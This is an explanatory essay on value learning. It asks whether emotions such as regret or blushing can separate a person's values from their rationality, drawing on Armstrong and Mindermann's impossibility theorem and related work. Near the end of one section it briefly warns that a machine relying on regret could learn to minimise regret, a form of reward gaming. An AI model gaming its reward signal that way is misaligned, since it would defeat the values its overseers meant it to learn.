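# Whether emotional reactions can separate a person's values from their rationality

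## Why behaviour cannot separate values from rationality

Economists, psychologists and engineers often need to know what a person values, but they usually have only the person's choices as evidence. People make mistakes, so someone who orders tea may like tea or may have misread the menu. To infer the person's values from the order, an observer has to assume something about how well the person turns values into actions, and the observer cannot learn that from the order either. Emotional reactions seem to provide the missing evidence, since a customer who tastes the tea and winces seems to have ordered it by mistake. Whether such a reaction can show this is disputed, and the dispute starts from a mathematical result about choices alone.

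The result belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a person's reward function from their recorded behaviour. A reward function gives each situation and action a number representing how much the person values it. Standard methods assume that the person chooses rationally, with at most random mistakes.

The methods work where that assumption is roughly right. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the field and its older counterpart in econometrics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

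Even if we assume rationality, though, behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee three times in four. The usual formula sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in value, so tea is worth about 1.1 more than coffee. The values could be 1.1 and 0, or 101.1 and 100, and the person would choose the same way. When choices follow one another over time, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour, since one can add a bonus for reaching a situation and subtract it on leaving without changing what the person does. These ambiguities are fairly mild. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

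All of this assumes that the person tends to choose the option with the higher value. If the customer tends to choose the one with the lower value, the same orders imply that the customer values coffee more, by 1.1.

### Policies, planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, dropped the premise and asked what an observer could still learn. In their framework, a person's policy, π, is what they do in every situation. The reward function, R, gives each combination of situation and action a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's good sense, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce the observed policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

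In this framework, the observer knows π perfectly from the start. This knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that never come up, and a situation can include everything that happened before it. Further experiments on behaviour would add nothing, because the observer can already predict their results.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that maps every reward function to π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

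Behaviour does rule out some combinations of planner and reward function. Once an observer fixes the reward function R, only the planners that turn R into the observed policy π remain, and fixing the planner narrows R in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann find this pattern in an earlier study by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, which tried to infer the preferences of less-than-rational artificial agents from how they moved around a simulated grid of restaurants. The study did well, but it allowed only six planners, none of them perverse. Even so, it could sometimes conclude only that either the agent's choices were very noisy or the agent was naive about future temptation.

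### Three ways to want tea

Simplify the café so that the customer always picks tea. At least three compatible pairs fit.

| Customer | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | −1 | picks the highest value | tea |
| Anti-rational coffee-lover | −1 | 1 | picks the lowest value | tea |
| Indifferent customer | 0 | 0 | outputs "tea" whatever the values are | tea |

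The indifferent customer is an example of the one-line proof. The planner's output doesn't depend on the reward function, so the customer would behave the same way if the zeros were replaced with any other numbers.

The coffee-lover is one case of a more general pattern. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does with any given values what p would do with the opposite values. If the reversed planner is given the reversed reward function, the two minus signs cancel: −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π. The behaviour is therefore the same in every situation. This holds whether or not p is rational. A customer with many ordinary human biases also has a counterpart with opposite values who would always order the same drinks. This negation symmetry is the part of the result that matters most for emotions.

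Opposite values can produce the same act even in rational people, who are more realistic examples than the anti-rational coffee-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably lacks the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is rational in both cases, given her estimate of Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that anyone who knew Alice could find out which explanation was true by watching her on other evenings, but they reply that people who judge each other this way are already using many assumptions about how minds work.

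### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that their result holds even if we prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, which is one way science discards silly hypotheses. Other "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning usually lose their force once hypotheses are weighted by simplicity.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. Let the shortest program for the policy have length L. No compatible pair can be much shorter than L, because anyone holding the pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The question is which pairs come close to that floor, and the ones that do are degenerate:

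- The indifferent planner with a reward function of zero. The planner is just the program for the policy, and the zero costs next to nothing.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate value, with a reward function worth 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. The reward function again contains the program for the policy, plus a line or two.
- The same greedy pair with both parts reversed.

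The greedy pair is absurd as a description of a whole life because it never counts an action as a mistake. It looks harmless in the café, where it also describes someone who wants tea. But if the customer mistakes the salt for the sugar one morning, the greedy pair implies that they wanted salted tea.

The proofs assume a reasonable description language, meaning one in which each of a few basic operations adds at most a constant C to a program's length. These operations are joining a planner to a reward function, writing "take the maximum", wrapping the policy in a few lines of code, and inserting a minus sign. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs have length at most L + 4C, where L is the length of the policy's program. If the program for a human policy were a billion bits long and C were a hundred, the degenerate pairs would be at most four hundred bits longer than the policy.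 Reversing any pair adds at most C. In a plain-language post on the same result, Armstrong puts the difference between a pair and its reversal at two minus signs.

The further claim that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The argument for it uses a record of errors, which gives how far the chosen action in each situation falls short of the most valuable one available at that moment. For the degenerate pairs this record is trivial, a constant 0 or a constant −1. For a sensible pair it should be intricate, because it has to reflect both human biases and long-term plans that give up something now for something later. A sensible pair yields both the policy and this record. If describing the record takes a lot of information even when the policy is already known, the sensible pair has to be longer than the policy by about that amount, and therefore longer than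 the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a simple route from the policy to the record of errors would undermine the argument, and they do not prove that none exists. It is quite possible that human behaviour is complicated precisely because something like a sensible planner working on sensible values generates it. In that case the shortest program for the policy might already contain the sensible pair, and the record of errors would add almost nothing to its length. The conjecture also has an awkward parallel in physics. One can "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions and adding laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

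The proved result still holds. If the sensible pair is the simplest, its reversal is within C of the simplest and has exactly the wrong values. A strict "shortest wins" rule might still favour the unreversed pair by a few bits, but those bits come from the choice of language and are not evidence about the customer. The rational tea-lover has no such advantage over the anti-rational coffee-lover in a language where "take the minimum" is as short as "take the maximum".

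Other measures of simplicity do not obviously make the idea work. Penalising running time as well as length may not count against the greedy pair. A naive version has to run the whole policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward function's source code avoids this extra work. Limiting the complexity of only one component also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pairs have about the simplest planners. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's post when the AI Alignment Forum republished it, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the techniques machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models. He thinks it suggests that those techniques would fail too.

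### What a wrong guess can cost

Guessing the wrong reward function can do substantial damage. Performance loss measures this damage as the value a person could have had under the best possible policy, minus the value they get under the policy someone follows on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its performance loss is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could incur.

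Suppose a helper has watched the customer order tea and must now order for them. If the helper brings tea, a tea-lover loses nothing and a coffee-lover loses 2, the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. Bringing coffee swaps the two losses, and with a coin toss either customer loses 1 on average. Whatever the helper does, the losses under R and −R add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The general proof works the same way. Any gain a policy makes under a reward function is an equal loss under its negative, so the two losses have a fixed total. Because every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, no amount of observation can reduce the helper's worst-case loss below that of the coin toss.

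The measure is harsh because it gives the coffee-lover as much weight as the tea-lover. A helper who was 99 percent sure of facing a tea-lover would bring tea and expect to lose only 0.02. But the helper cannot get that confidence from the orders and would have to get it from somewhere else.

The bound and the trick behind it go back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies a machine that sees its own rewards through a possibly faulty sensor. The paper pairs each true reward function with its reverse, and each fault with a reversed fault, so that the readings are identical. In one example, a robot gets high readings from standing in the shower, and without further information it cannot tell whether showers are good or its sensor is broken. The researchers did not find this surprising, because they had allowed every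 conceivable fault. They concluded that one has to state how the observed signal depends on the true reward, and this is also necessary when the signal is an emotion.

### Normative assumptions

In ordinary life, we conclude that the customer likes tea because we assume that people who can see both drinks, and can have either, mostly take the one they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that favours one compatible pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Because both pairs produce the same behaviour, no observation of behaviour could support the assumption or count against it. Formally, it adjusts the probability we assign to each pair before seeing any evidence. The rationality premise of inverse reinforcement learning is a strong normative assumption.

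Armstrong's post gives a simple example. A machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then it presses another. We know its entire program. Perhaps the machine values pressing the first button, and the switch is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it valued pressing the second button all along, and the switch freed it to do so, like freeing a person from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps the switch changes what gives it pleasure, and it acts rationally throughout. Each reading fits the program completely, so choosing one requires a normative assumption.

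Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's observation that no set of facts about what is entails a conclusion about what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, since what a person values is arguably a fact about that person, but in both cases the available facts do not entail the conclusion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the point to criticise current methods of training AI on human data, which all rely on records of what people chose, ranked or corrected. A person who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to steer the system. The essay also treats the idea that values take the form of a single reward function as a hidden normative commitment. One can doubt that claim and still accept the narrower result that, even if a reward function exists, behaviour cannot identify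 it.

A useful normative assumption should be modest, give a reason to choose between R and −R, and be one that people would accept on reflection. Ruling out only the fully indifferent planner achieves little, because a planner that is indifferent in almost every situation would still be allowed. Requiring the planner to respond to values in some way does not favour any pair of planner and reward function over its reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest treating expressions of shame and regret as information about the reward function.

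### Affective signals, and two things called regret

An affective signal is any observable trace of emotion. *How much Fear?*, a study of public preferences about wildlife conservation, follows the common practice of dividing measures of emotion into self-reports, behaviour, bodily changes and brain activity. The café customer might say "I should have had the coffee", or grimace. A sensor on the palm might detect more sweat, and a brain scanner might detect a response to the first sip.

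Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, review several methods of measuring emotion and conclude that bodily and facial measures capture components of an emotion without directly assessing the experience. Skin conductance tracks arousal but cannot distinguish one emotion from another. It also responds to novelty and deep breathing, and in roughly a tenth of people it does not vary at all. Software may classify a concentrating person's face as angry. Self-report comes closest to the experience, but very different sequences of feeling can produce the same rating when people give only one afterwards. So an observer who wants to infer a reward function from a grimace must first infer the emotion from the grimace and then the value from the emotion, and the first inference is already uncertain.

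The word "regret" has two unrelated uses in this literature. In psychology it names an emotion. *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* (Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2021) quotes a widely accepted definition of it as "a comparison-based emotion of self-blame", which people feel when they realise or imagine that a different decision would have left them better off. On the standard account, disappointment instead comes from comparing the outcome with what the person expected. A customer whose tea is worse than expected is therefore disappointed, but feels regret only on thinking that coffee would have been the better choice.

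In machine learning, "regret" usually means performance loss, not an emotion. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word in this technical sense in their theorem, then use it for the emotion a few pages later. The technical sense remains common in work on learning from human judgements. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) both discuss a "regret preference model", in which people compare two short stretches of behaviour by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions.

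Regret and performance loss can each occur without the other. A customer who never learns that the coffee was superb suffers a performance loss but feels no regret. In two experiments on imagined career decisions, each with 336 participants, Matarazzo and colleagues found that when circumstances had forced the choice, people attributed strong regret to the chooser even if things had turned out well. Performance loss also cannot serve as evidence about the reward function R, because nobody can calculate it without already knowing R. Regret at least leaves traces that an observer can record before knowing what the person values.

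Whether those traces help depends on whether they are part of the policy π. The policy covers everything a person does in every situation, and a grimace or a muttered complaint about the tea is arguably something the person does. Affective signals may carry information about R that π lacks, or the rational tea-lover and the anti-rational coffee-lover may grimace at exactly the same moments.

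## The case that emotions anchor values

In the first version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant in a spelling bee who stumbles over the word "normative", curses and turns red. Anyone in the audience would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly and failed. But the theorem allows other conclusions. A greedy planner also fits the scene if the contestant's reward function gives 1 to misspelling the word, 1 to cursing afterwards and 1 to going red. On that reading, the contestant did not fail, and went red because doing so earned reward.

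Armstrong and Mindermann propose ruling out this reading by assumption. They would treat shame and regret as "normative information about their reward, not simply as speech acts or body acts". A speech act here is an utterance considered only as something a person does. The blush is still part of the contestant's policy, but the audience may now also use it to choose between explanations that predict it equally well.

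### The argument from shared judgement

The proposal starts from the fact that people constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so neither behaviour alone nor a preference for simple explanations can have produced that agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

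In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong writes that feelings of regret, such as "I shouldn't have done that!", seem to be among the main reasons people believe they have particular values, which are generally the opposite of whatever they regret. A machine that assumed that regret reveals values would be copying something people already do.

The argument gives good reason to think that observers share assumptions that go beyond the data. Those assumptions could still be false, since a whole species could agree on a mistake. Armstrong does not see this as a defect, because he wants to use the human idea of rationality to define a person's values, and so has no independent standard by which to judge that idea wrong.

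A more practical worry is that people agree less than the argument implies. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves collect evidence of this in a later version of the paper. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard axiom of decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change the values people report. The shared assumptions therefore settle easy cases like the speller's but help less where people already dispute what counts as an error.

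### Regretting the outcome and regretting the decision

Regret can concern how things turned out or how one decided, and an observer can learn different things from each. Suppose the café has changed its beans and the coffee is now superb. One customer orders tea, smells a neighbour's cup and wishes they had ordered coffee. They could not have known, so they do not blame themselves. Another customer had read about the new beans and meant to order coffee, but asked for tea out of habit and blames themselves for it. Taken at face value, both reactions show that the customer would rather have had the coffee, but only the second also shows a fault in how the customer got from their values to their order.

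An observer who knows only how a person feels about outcomes learns something about the person's reward function but cannot tell poor judgement from bad luck. Regret about a decision can reveal poor judgement even when the luck was good. Someone who bets the rent on a horse and wins may be delighted with the money but still horrified at having placed the bet. An observer who saw only the bet and the winnings could not tell that the gambler considers the bet a mistake.

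In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong says that regret of this second kind helps people see themselves as "partially irrational agents". The degenerate pairs cannot describe such agents, yet most people regret some of their decisions and stand by the rest. If those regrets were accurate and complete, they would match the errors recorded in a sensible pair, and the observer could use them to identify where the planner fails.

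Psychologists divide regret in much the same way. In *Regret in Decision Making*, Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg treat the unfavourable comparison and the self-blame as separate core components. Disappointment also starts from a comparison, as Zeelenberg et al. point out, so an observer may learn about as much from it as from regret about what a person was hoping for. The self-blame in regret adds information about the planner.

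Self-blame can also appear before a person knows how a choice turned out. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, a four-year study of people who had chosen a screening test, measured regret before the participants' results were known. The researchers reasoned from this timing that the regret more likely came from a bad decision process than from a bad result. But some participants may simply have come to dread the test they had picked.

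It is harder to show that self-blame identifies real faults. Matarazzo and colleagues' results on forced choices suggest that people expect regret even when there was little decision to criticise. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that we cannot just adopt a person's own assessment of their rationality, because it varies with their history and with how they are asked. Regret about a decision is such an assessment. A person raised to feel guilty about resting will regret a sensible day off, and an observer who trusted that regret would wrongly record the day off as an error.

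### When a shift in price is a bias

Armstrong also uses emotions to interpret behaviour that nobody regrets. His example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and Armstrong has yet to hear anyone argue that people really value products at prices close to random numbers they have just heard.

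In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines two variations. In the first, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead of mentioning a random number, and Armstrong would bet that buyers pay more after the compliment. In the second, the buyer also knows that the exchange, including the final offer, will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the shift in price a bias when a random number causes it, perfectly rational when the insult or compliment is public, and somewhere in between when it is private.

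Behaviour cannot justify this difference in treatment, as an invented example shows. Suppose a buyer offers £4 for a mug in one condition and £6 in the other. Perhaps the mug is worth £5 to them in both conditions, and their planner sets the first offer £1 too low and the second £1 too high. Or the planner could be faultless, and the purchase itself worth more to them in the second condition. Both accounts fit the offers, whether the conditions differ by a random number, a private insult or a public one. Yet most people would choose the first account for the random number and the second for the public insult, because buying from someone who has just humiliated you hurts your pride.

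Armstrong argues that people judge rationality by combining logic with a theory of what should not matter. He prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch. Nobody finds this irrational, because people accept time and appetite as reasons for wanting different food, but they do not accept a random number as a reason. Observers often use emotions to decide what counts as a reason. The usual anchoring experiment takes place in a calm, formal setting where the buyer has no strong feelings, so observers find no value to explain the shift and call it a mistake. An insult brings in feelings that observers recognise as a source of values, and an audience adds social judgement.

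Armstrong adds that people understand themselves through narratives built from a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than thousands of separate likings. A lone fondness for high numbers would not fit such a narrative. People would call it a quirk or a compulsion and assume they could lose it without changing who they are.

Emotional stakes are an unreliable sign of value, however. Someone terrified of a harmless spider has a great deal at stake emotionally, yet most people, often including the sufferer, call the fear irrational. A person can also pay into a pension for thirty years and value it highly without feeling much about it. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the related problem that someone who greatly enjoyed being anchored might happily pay extra for the pleasure. Ruling this out requires a psychological account of the sorts of things people care about, which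 is close to what the emotions were supposed to provide.

Armstrong offers all this as a starting point. He never ran the three versions of the experiment, he describes the account as "all a bit vague", and he expects different people and cultures to resolve the same conflicts differently. He suggests that researchers first pick out the emotions and narratives they consider important, then train a machine to recognise them, at least roughly, and use them to interpret what people say about their values. Armstrong prefers this to training on people's statements alone, because people lie and mislead, and any labels marking the lies would come from people too. He admits that the same is true of labels for emotions. On his account, emotions serve as categories for interpreting other evidence, and people still have to choose the categories. He and Mindermann also warn that a machine that relied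 on regret alone might learn to minimise regret.

### Feelings as stored values

So far the case rests on people treating emotions as a guide to values. Sotala (2016) suggests in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that emotions might actually be such a guide, because the brain may use feelings to store its values.

His argument begins with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how to obtain reward. The theory distinguishes reward from value. Reward comes at a particular moment, as when a thirsty person drinks. The value of a situation s is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, given how it is going to behave:

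V(s) = expected sum of the rewards that follow s

Sotala argues that evolution gave animals rewards for doing what had helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, since no animal can observe its own lifetime reproductive success. Each brain then has to learn which situations lead to those rewards. Filling a kettle, for example, has value because it leads to tea, though it is not rewarding in itself. The brain can learn such values efficiently only if it groups situations of similar value, and Sotala suggests that it uses concepts to do so. On this theory, human values are concepts that people formed from rewarding situations and came to value for their own sake. The positive or negative feeling attached to a concept, its affect, would hold at least part of the value function.

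Several findings fit the view that emotions anchor values. The feelings that high-school students attached to images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Affect also changes with need, as a value function should. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes but come to like them when deprived of salt. And affect spreads from an event to whatever tends to precede it. Someone afraid of snakes may start refusing trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it.

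These findings make it plausible that affect and learned value are closely related, but they are weaker support for using affect to separate values from errors. To the extent that feelings predict what people do, they add nothing to what we can already learn from behaviour, so they help only where feelings and behaviour differ.

A further difficulty is that V depends on what the person expects and how they will act, as well as on their rewards. Suppose the rational tea-lover, who gives tea a reward of 1 and coffee −1, wrongly believes there is a 90 percent chance that the café has run out of tea and will serve them coffee. The expected value of going in is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the café feels unappealing even though it has the drink they love. If affect encodes V, their reluctance reflects both their reward function and a false belief, and an observer would still have to separate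 the two.

Sotala also acknowledges that the brain's value function may lie partly outside affect. Research on food reward has found that wanting something and liking it depend on distinct brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala ties values to liking because wanting without liking seems closer to an undesired compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. It needs more work because rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it and found that they now like it.

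He also concedes that the theory does not fully explain inner conflict. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it does not explain why the addict keeps using drugs. This is a serious omission here because addiction is one of the clearest cases of behaviour that seems to depart from a person's values. The theory was also not specific enough in 2016 to yield new predictions.

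### When feelings conflict

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might bear on AI, bases his account on something closer to wanting, which he calls valence. *Valence series: Introduction* (2023) describes it as a signal that makes the brain keep or discard its current thought. If the thought is a plan and its valence is positive, the person tends to carry it out. Byrnes considers it almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. A person cannot identify a mistake from this kind of valence alone, because the mistaken act had positive valence too.

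Byrnes deals with conflict by giving valence to thoughts about one's own desires. In *Valence & Normativity*, a smoker finds the idea of a cigarette appealing and the idea of having that urge repellent. Whether the smoker lights up depends on which thought has their attention. What people say about their values tends to reflect the second kind of thought, because speaking makes them think about how they will come across. Someone can therefore sincerely say they value being a good friend while being a bad one.

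Byrnes uses emotion to check such statements. If the bad friend really holds the value, Byrnes expects them to feel bad about their conduct, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. He would conclude that they never held the value only if they did none of these things. Under this test, feelings outweigh both words and actions as evidence of a person's values, which is a strong form of the anchoring idea. The test is also very lenient, because a person who never thinks about their failings as a friend passes, even though they may just be indifferent.

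A more cautious version treats each feeling as evidence about a person's values, but evidence the person can overrule. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them as they would any other belief, with felt reward as the evidence. In their example, a person tries escamoles, enjoys them and decides that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Later, the person reflects that putting any insect in their mouth would disgust them, whatever their values, and partly restores their first opinion.

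Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose the person initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that eating escamoles conflicts with their values. If they would feel disgust 80 percent of the time when it does and 10 percent when it does not, feeling disgust raises the chance to 77 percent. But if an automatic aversion to insects makes those figures 95 and 90 percent, feeling disgust raises the chance only to 31 percent.

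The same reasoning lets someone with a phobia discount their terror of a spider, whereas Armstrong's appeal to emotional stakes could not. But it works only if the person has some idea how often they would feel disgust or terror under each hypothesis about their values, and they can't learn that from the feeling itself.

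## The case that an emotion is one more behaviour

To discount a feeling of disgust, a person needs to know how often they would feel it whatever their values were. An observer needs to know the same about every grimace and apology. The case against emotions as anchors starts from this need. It treats an emotional reaction as more of the behaviour that the observer already had, and it has three steps:

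1. An expression is something the person does, so it belongs among their actions.
2. A reaction to a past event is a response to a situation whose description includes that event.
3. Choices and expressions therefore form one larger policy, and the impossibility result holds for every policy.

The second step deals with regret, which concerns the past. A situation in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework can include what happened before it, so "holding a cup of tea" can become "holding a cup of tea, having passed up the coffee". This adds many more situations but doesn't change the framework.

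The third step relies on the theorem that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof works for any kind of action. Suppose the café customer orders tea, tastes it and grimaces. If reward functions also assign values to grimaces and smiles, there are at least four compatible pairs.

| Customer | Value of tea, coffee | Value of grimacing, smiling | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-lover who ordered by mistake | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | picks the lowest value when ordering, the highest when reacting |
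| Tea-lover whose face misfires | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | picks the highest value when ordering, the lowest when reacting |
| Tea-lover who likes to seem hard to please | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | always picks the highest value |
| Coffee-lover who gets everything wrong | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | always picks the lowest value |

The grimace adds a column to the table but doesn't remove the negation symmetry. Most people would assume that the customer ordered by mistake, but if we reverse that customer's values and planner, we get the tea-lover whose face misfires, who orders the same drink and makes the same face.

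The argument doesn't require giving a grimace a value of its own, which may seem artificial. If the reward function covers only drinks and the planner produces both the order and the face, the reversed planner, given the reversed values for drinks, still produces the same orders and faces.

In an example from Armstrong, a coin toss decides whether someone receives a sword or an iPhone, and the person then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If they are fully rational and their words are just another act, we learn only that they prefer saying "happy" after a sword and "unhappy" after a phone. We can't infer how much they value the sword, because the gift was chosen by coin toss. They may have wanted the sword, the phone or neither.

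Armstrong and Mindermann accept all this, including in the case of the blushing speller. The enlarged-policy argument refutes the more natural idea that emotions can supply the missing evidence without an added assumption. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because they propose adding one.

### Feelings as further facts

Their appeal to Hume makes the same point. In their version, nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without assuming something about how the "ought" influences the "is". A grimace is one more thing that is. Bayes' rule shows where the assumption enters. For an expression e,

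P(R | e) ∝ P(e | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is the probability the observer gave the reward function R before seeing the expression, and P(e | R) is the probability of the expression e in someone with those values. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether the customer likes tea. If people who dislike tea grimace at it eight times as often as people who like it, the grimace makes the odds eight to one that the customer dislikes it. If people who like tea grimace eight times as often, the odds are eight to one that the customer likes it. The observer can't tell which is true by counting grimaces, because they would first have to know which of the grimacing people like tea.

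Citing Hume in support of this case is awkward, because he thought that moral judgement itself rests on feeling. Even if displeasure at the tea is a way of disvaluing it, as one could argue, and not just evidence about values, the observer sees only the grimace and still has to infer the displeasure.

Even many expressions taken together may not leave only the sensible explanation. Armstrong's post *Poker example* gives some reason for this doubt. In it, Alice is playing poker against Bob and may want either his money or Bob himself. If she could raise as well as call or fold, her play would probably reveal more, but the richer game would also allow more theories about how she expects Bob to react, and more possible motives, including a mixture of the two. Her earlier hands may not help either, because an Alice who wants Bob may have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating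 a worthy opponent. Her own account may also be unreliable, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual preferences. Armstrong concludes only that it is not clear that a more realistic version of the problem is any easier. He doesn't show that the possible explanations always grow as fast as the evidence, and in everyday life they often seem not to.

### Nobody chooses to blush

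The first step is the easiest to doubt. A planner turns values into choices, but people don't choose to blush, and many would rather not. If the process that picks letters and drinks plays no part in the speller's blush, a fault in that process cannot distort the blush. This threatens the negation symmetry, which needs two minus signs that cancel. If the blush depends only on the reward function, reversing the reward function changes the blush, and no second minus sign changes it back. The reversed pair would then predict a calm face where the audience saw a red one.

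The reply makes explanations that involve acting much less plausible, because few people can blush on purpose, whereas a tea-lover can fake a grimace.

Even so, an involuntary reaction can be part of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy includes what a person does under manipulation, drugs and even coercive brain surgery, when the person has little choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such cases with a planner that is fully rational in ordinary situations and indifferent once someone else has taken control. A similar planner, rational about letters and indifferent about blood flow, fits the speller. On that description, the speller would have blushed whatever they valued, so the blush carries no information about their values.

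If we reject that description and insist that the blush depends on the speller's values, we need to know how. We can call the rule that takes values to blushes the response link, f, and define a reversed link, −f, by (−f)(R) = f(−R). A speller with values −R and link −f then blushes at the same moments as a speller with values R and link f. This brings back the second minus sign, and only an assumption that fixes f can remove it.

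We feel sure that the speller is embarrassed about the mistake because of the circumstances and what the speller says and does. We need this other evidence because people also go red when someone praises them or after a glass of wine. But this evidence is the rest of the policy, which we already could not interpret without assumptions.

Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour does not automatically show what the behaviour means. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One calls when her cards make a win likely, and the other calls when Bob's manner makes a loss likely. Both make the same call, yet a reader can see at once which Alice wants the money. The reader can tell only by trusting that variables with names like "card estimate" and "player estimate" mean what they seem to mean, and a blush has no such label.

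### A smile as an approximately rational choice

An engineer who wants a robot to learn from people's reactions has to write down the missing rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes based on what each option means for the robot's behaviour. The person need not intend it as feedback. Someone who panics and switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad. Jeon and colleagues describe people as leaking information in this way. They do not discuss smiles, but their recipe is easy to extend to them.

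For a smile, the options would be a set of expressions, C. In the simpler form of their model, the probability that a person with reward function R shows the expression c is

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every expression c′ in C. To use the formula, the observer has to supply two things. One is the rationality level, β, which sets how strongly values govern the choice. The other is the mapping ψ, which assigns an outcome to each expression, since R gives values to outcomes and not to faces.

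Suppose the customer can smile at the tea, which leads the waiter to bring tea again, or grimace, which leads the waiter to bring coffee. With β = 1, a tea-lover who values tea at 1 and coffee at −1 smiles with probability e/(e + 1/e), or about 88 percent. A coffee-lover with the opposite values smiles 12 percent of the time. A waiter who starts with even odds and sees a smile should therefore be 88 percent sure that the customer is a tea-lover. At β = 0, the smile is random and gives no evidence of which drink the customer prefers. At β = −1, the waiter should be 88 percent sure that a smiling customer is a coffee-lover. The same is true if β stays at 1 but a smile brings coffee and a grimace brings tea.

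The formula uses β and R only as a product, and (−β) × (−R) = β × R, so the negation symmetry remains. Jeon and colleagues avoid the reversed reading by defining a reward-rational choice as one that approximately maximises reward. It is reasonable to assume that most people choose this way, but the robot does not learn this from their facial expressions.

Inferring what someone wanted from the consequences of their behaviour works badly for a blush. It would suggest that the speller wanted to reveal their embarrassment to a roomful of people, which is close to the absurd reading that the audience rejected.

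A different mapping avoids this. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. They therefore map a punishment to the behaviour the person expected, and infer that the person values that behaviour more than what the robot did. We could similarly map the blush to the correct spelling the contestant had hoped for. This gives the sensible reading, but only because whoever wrote the mapping already knew what a blush meant.

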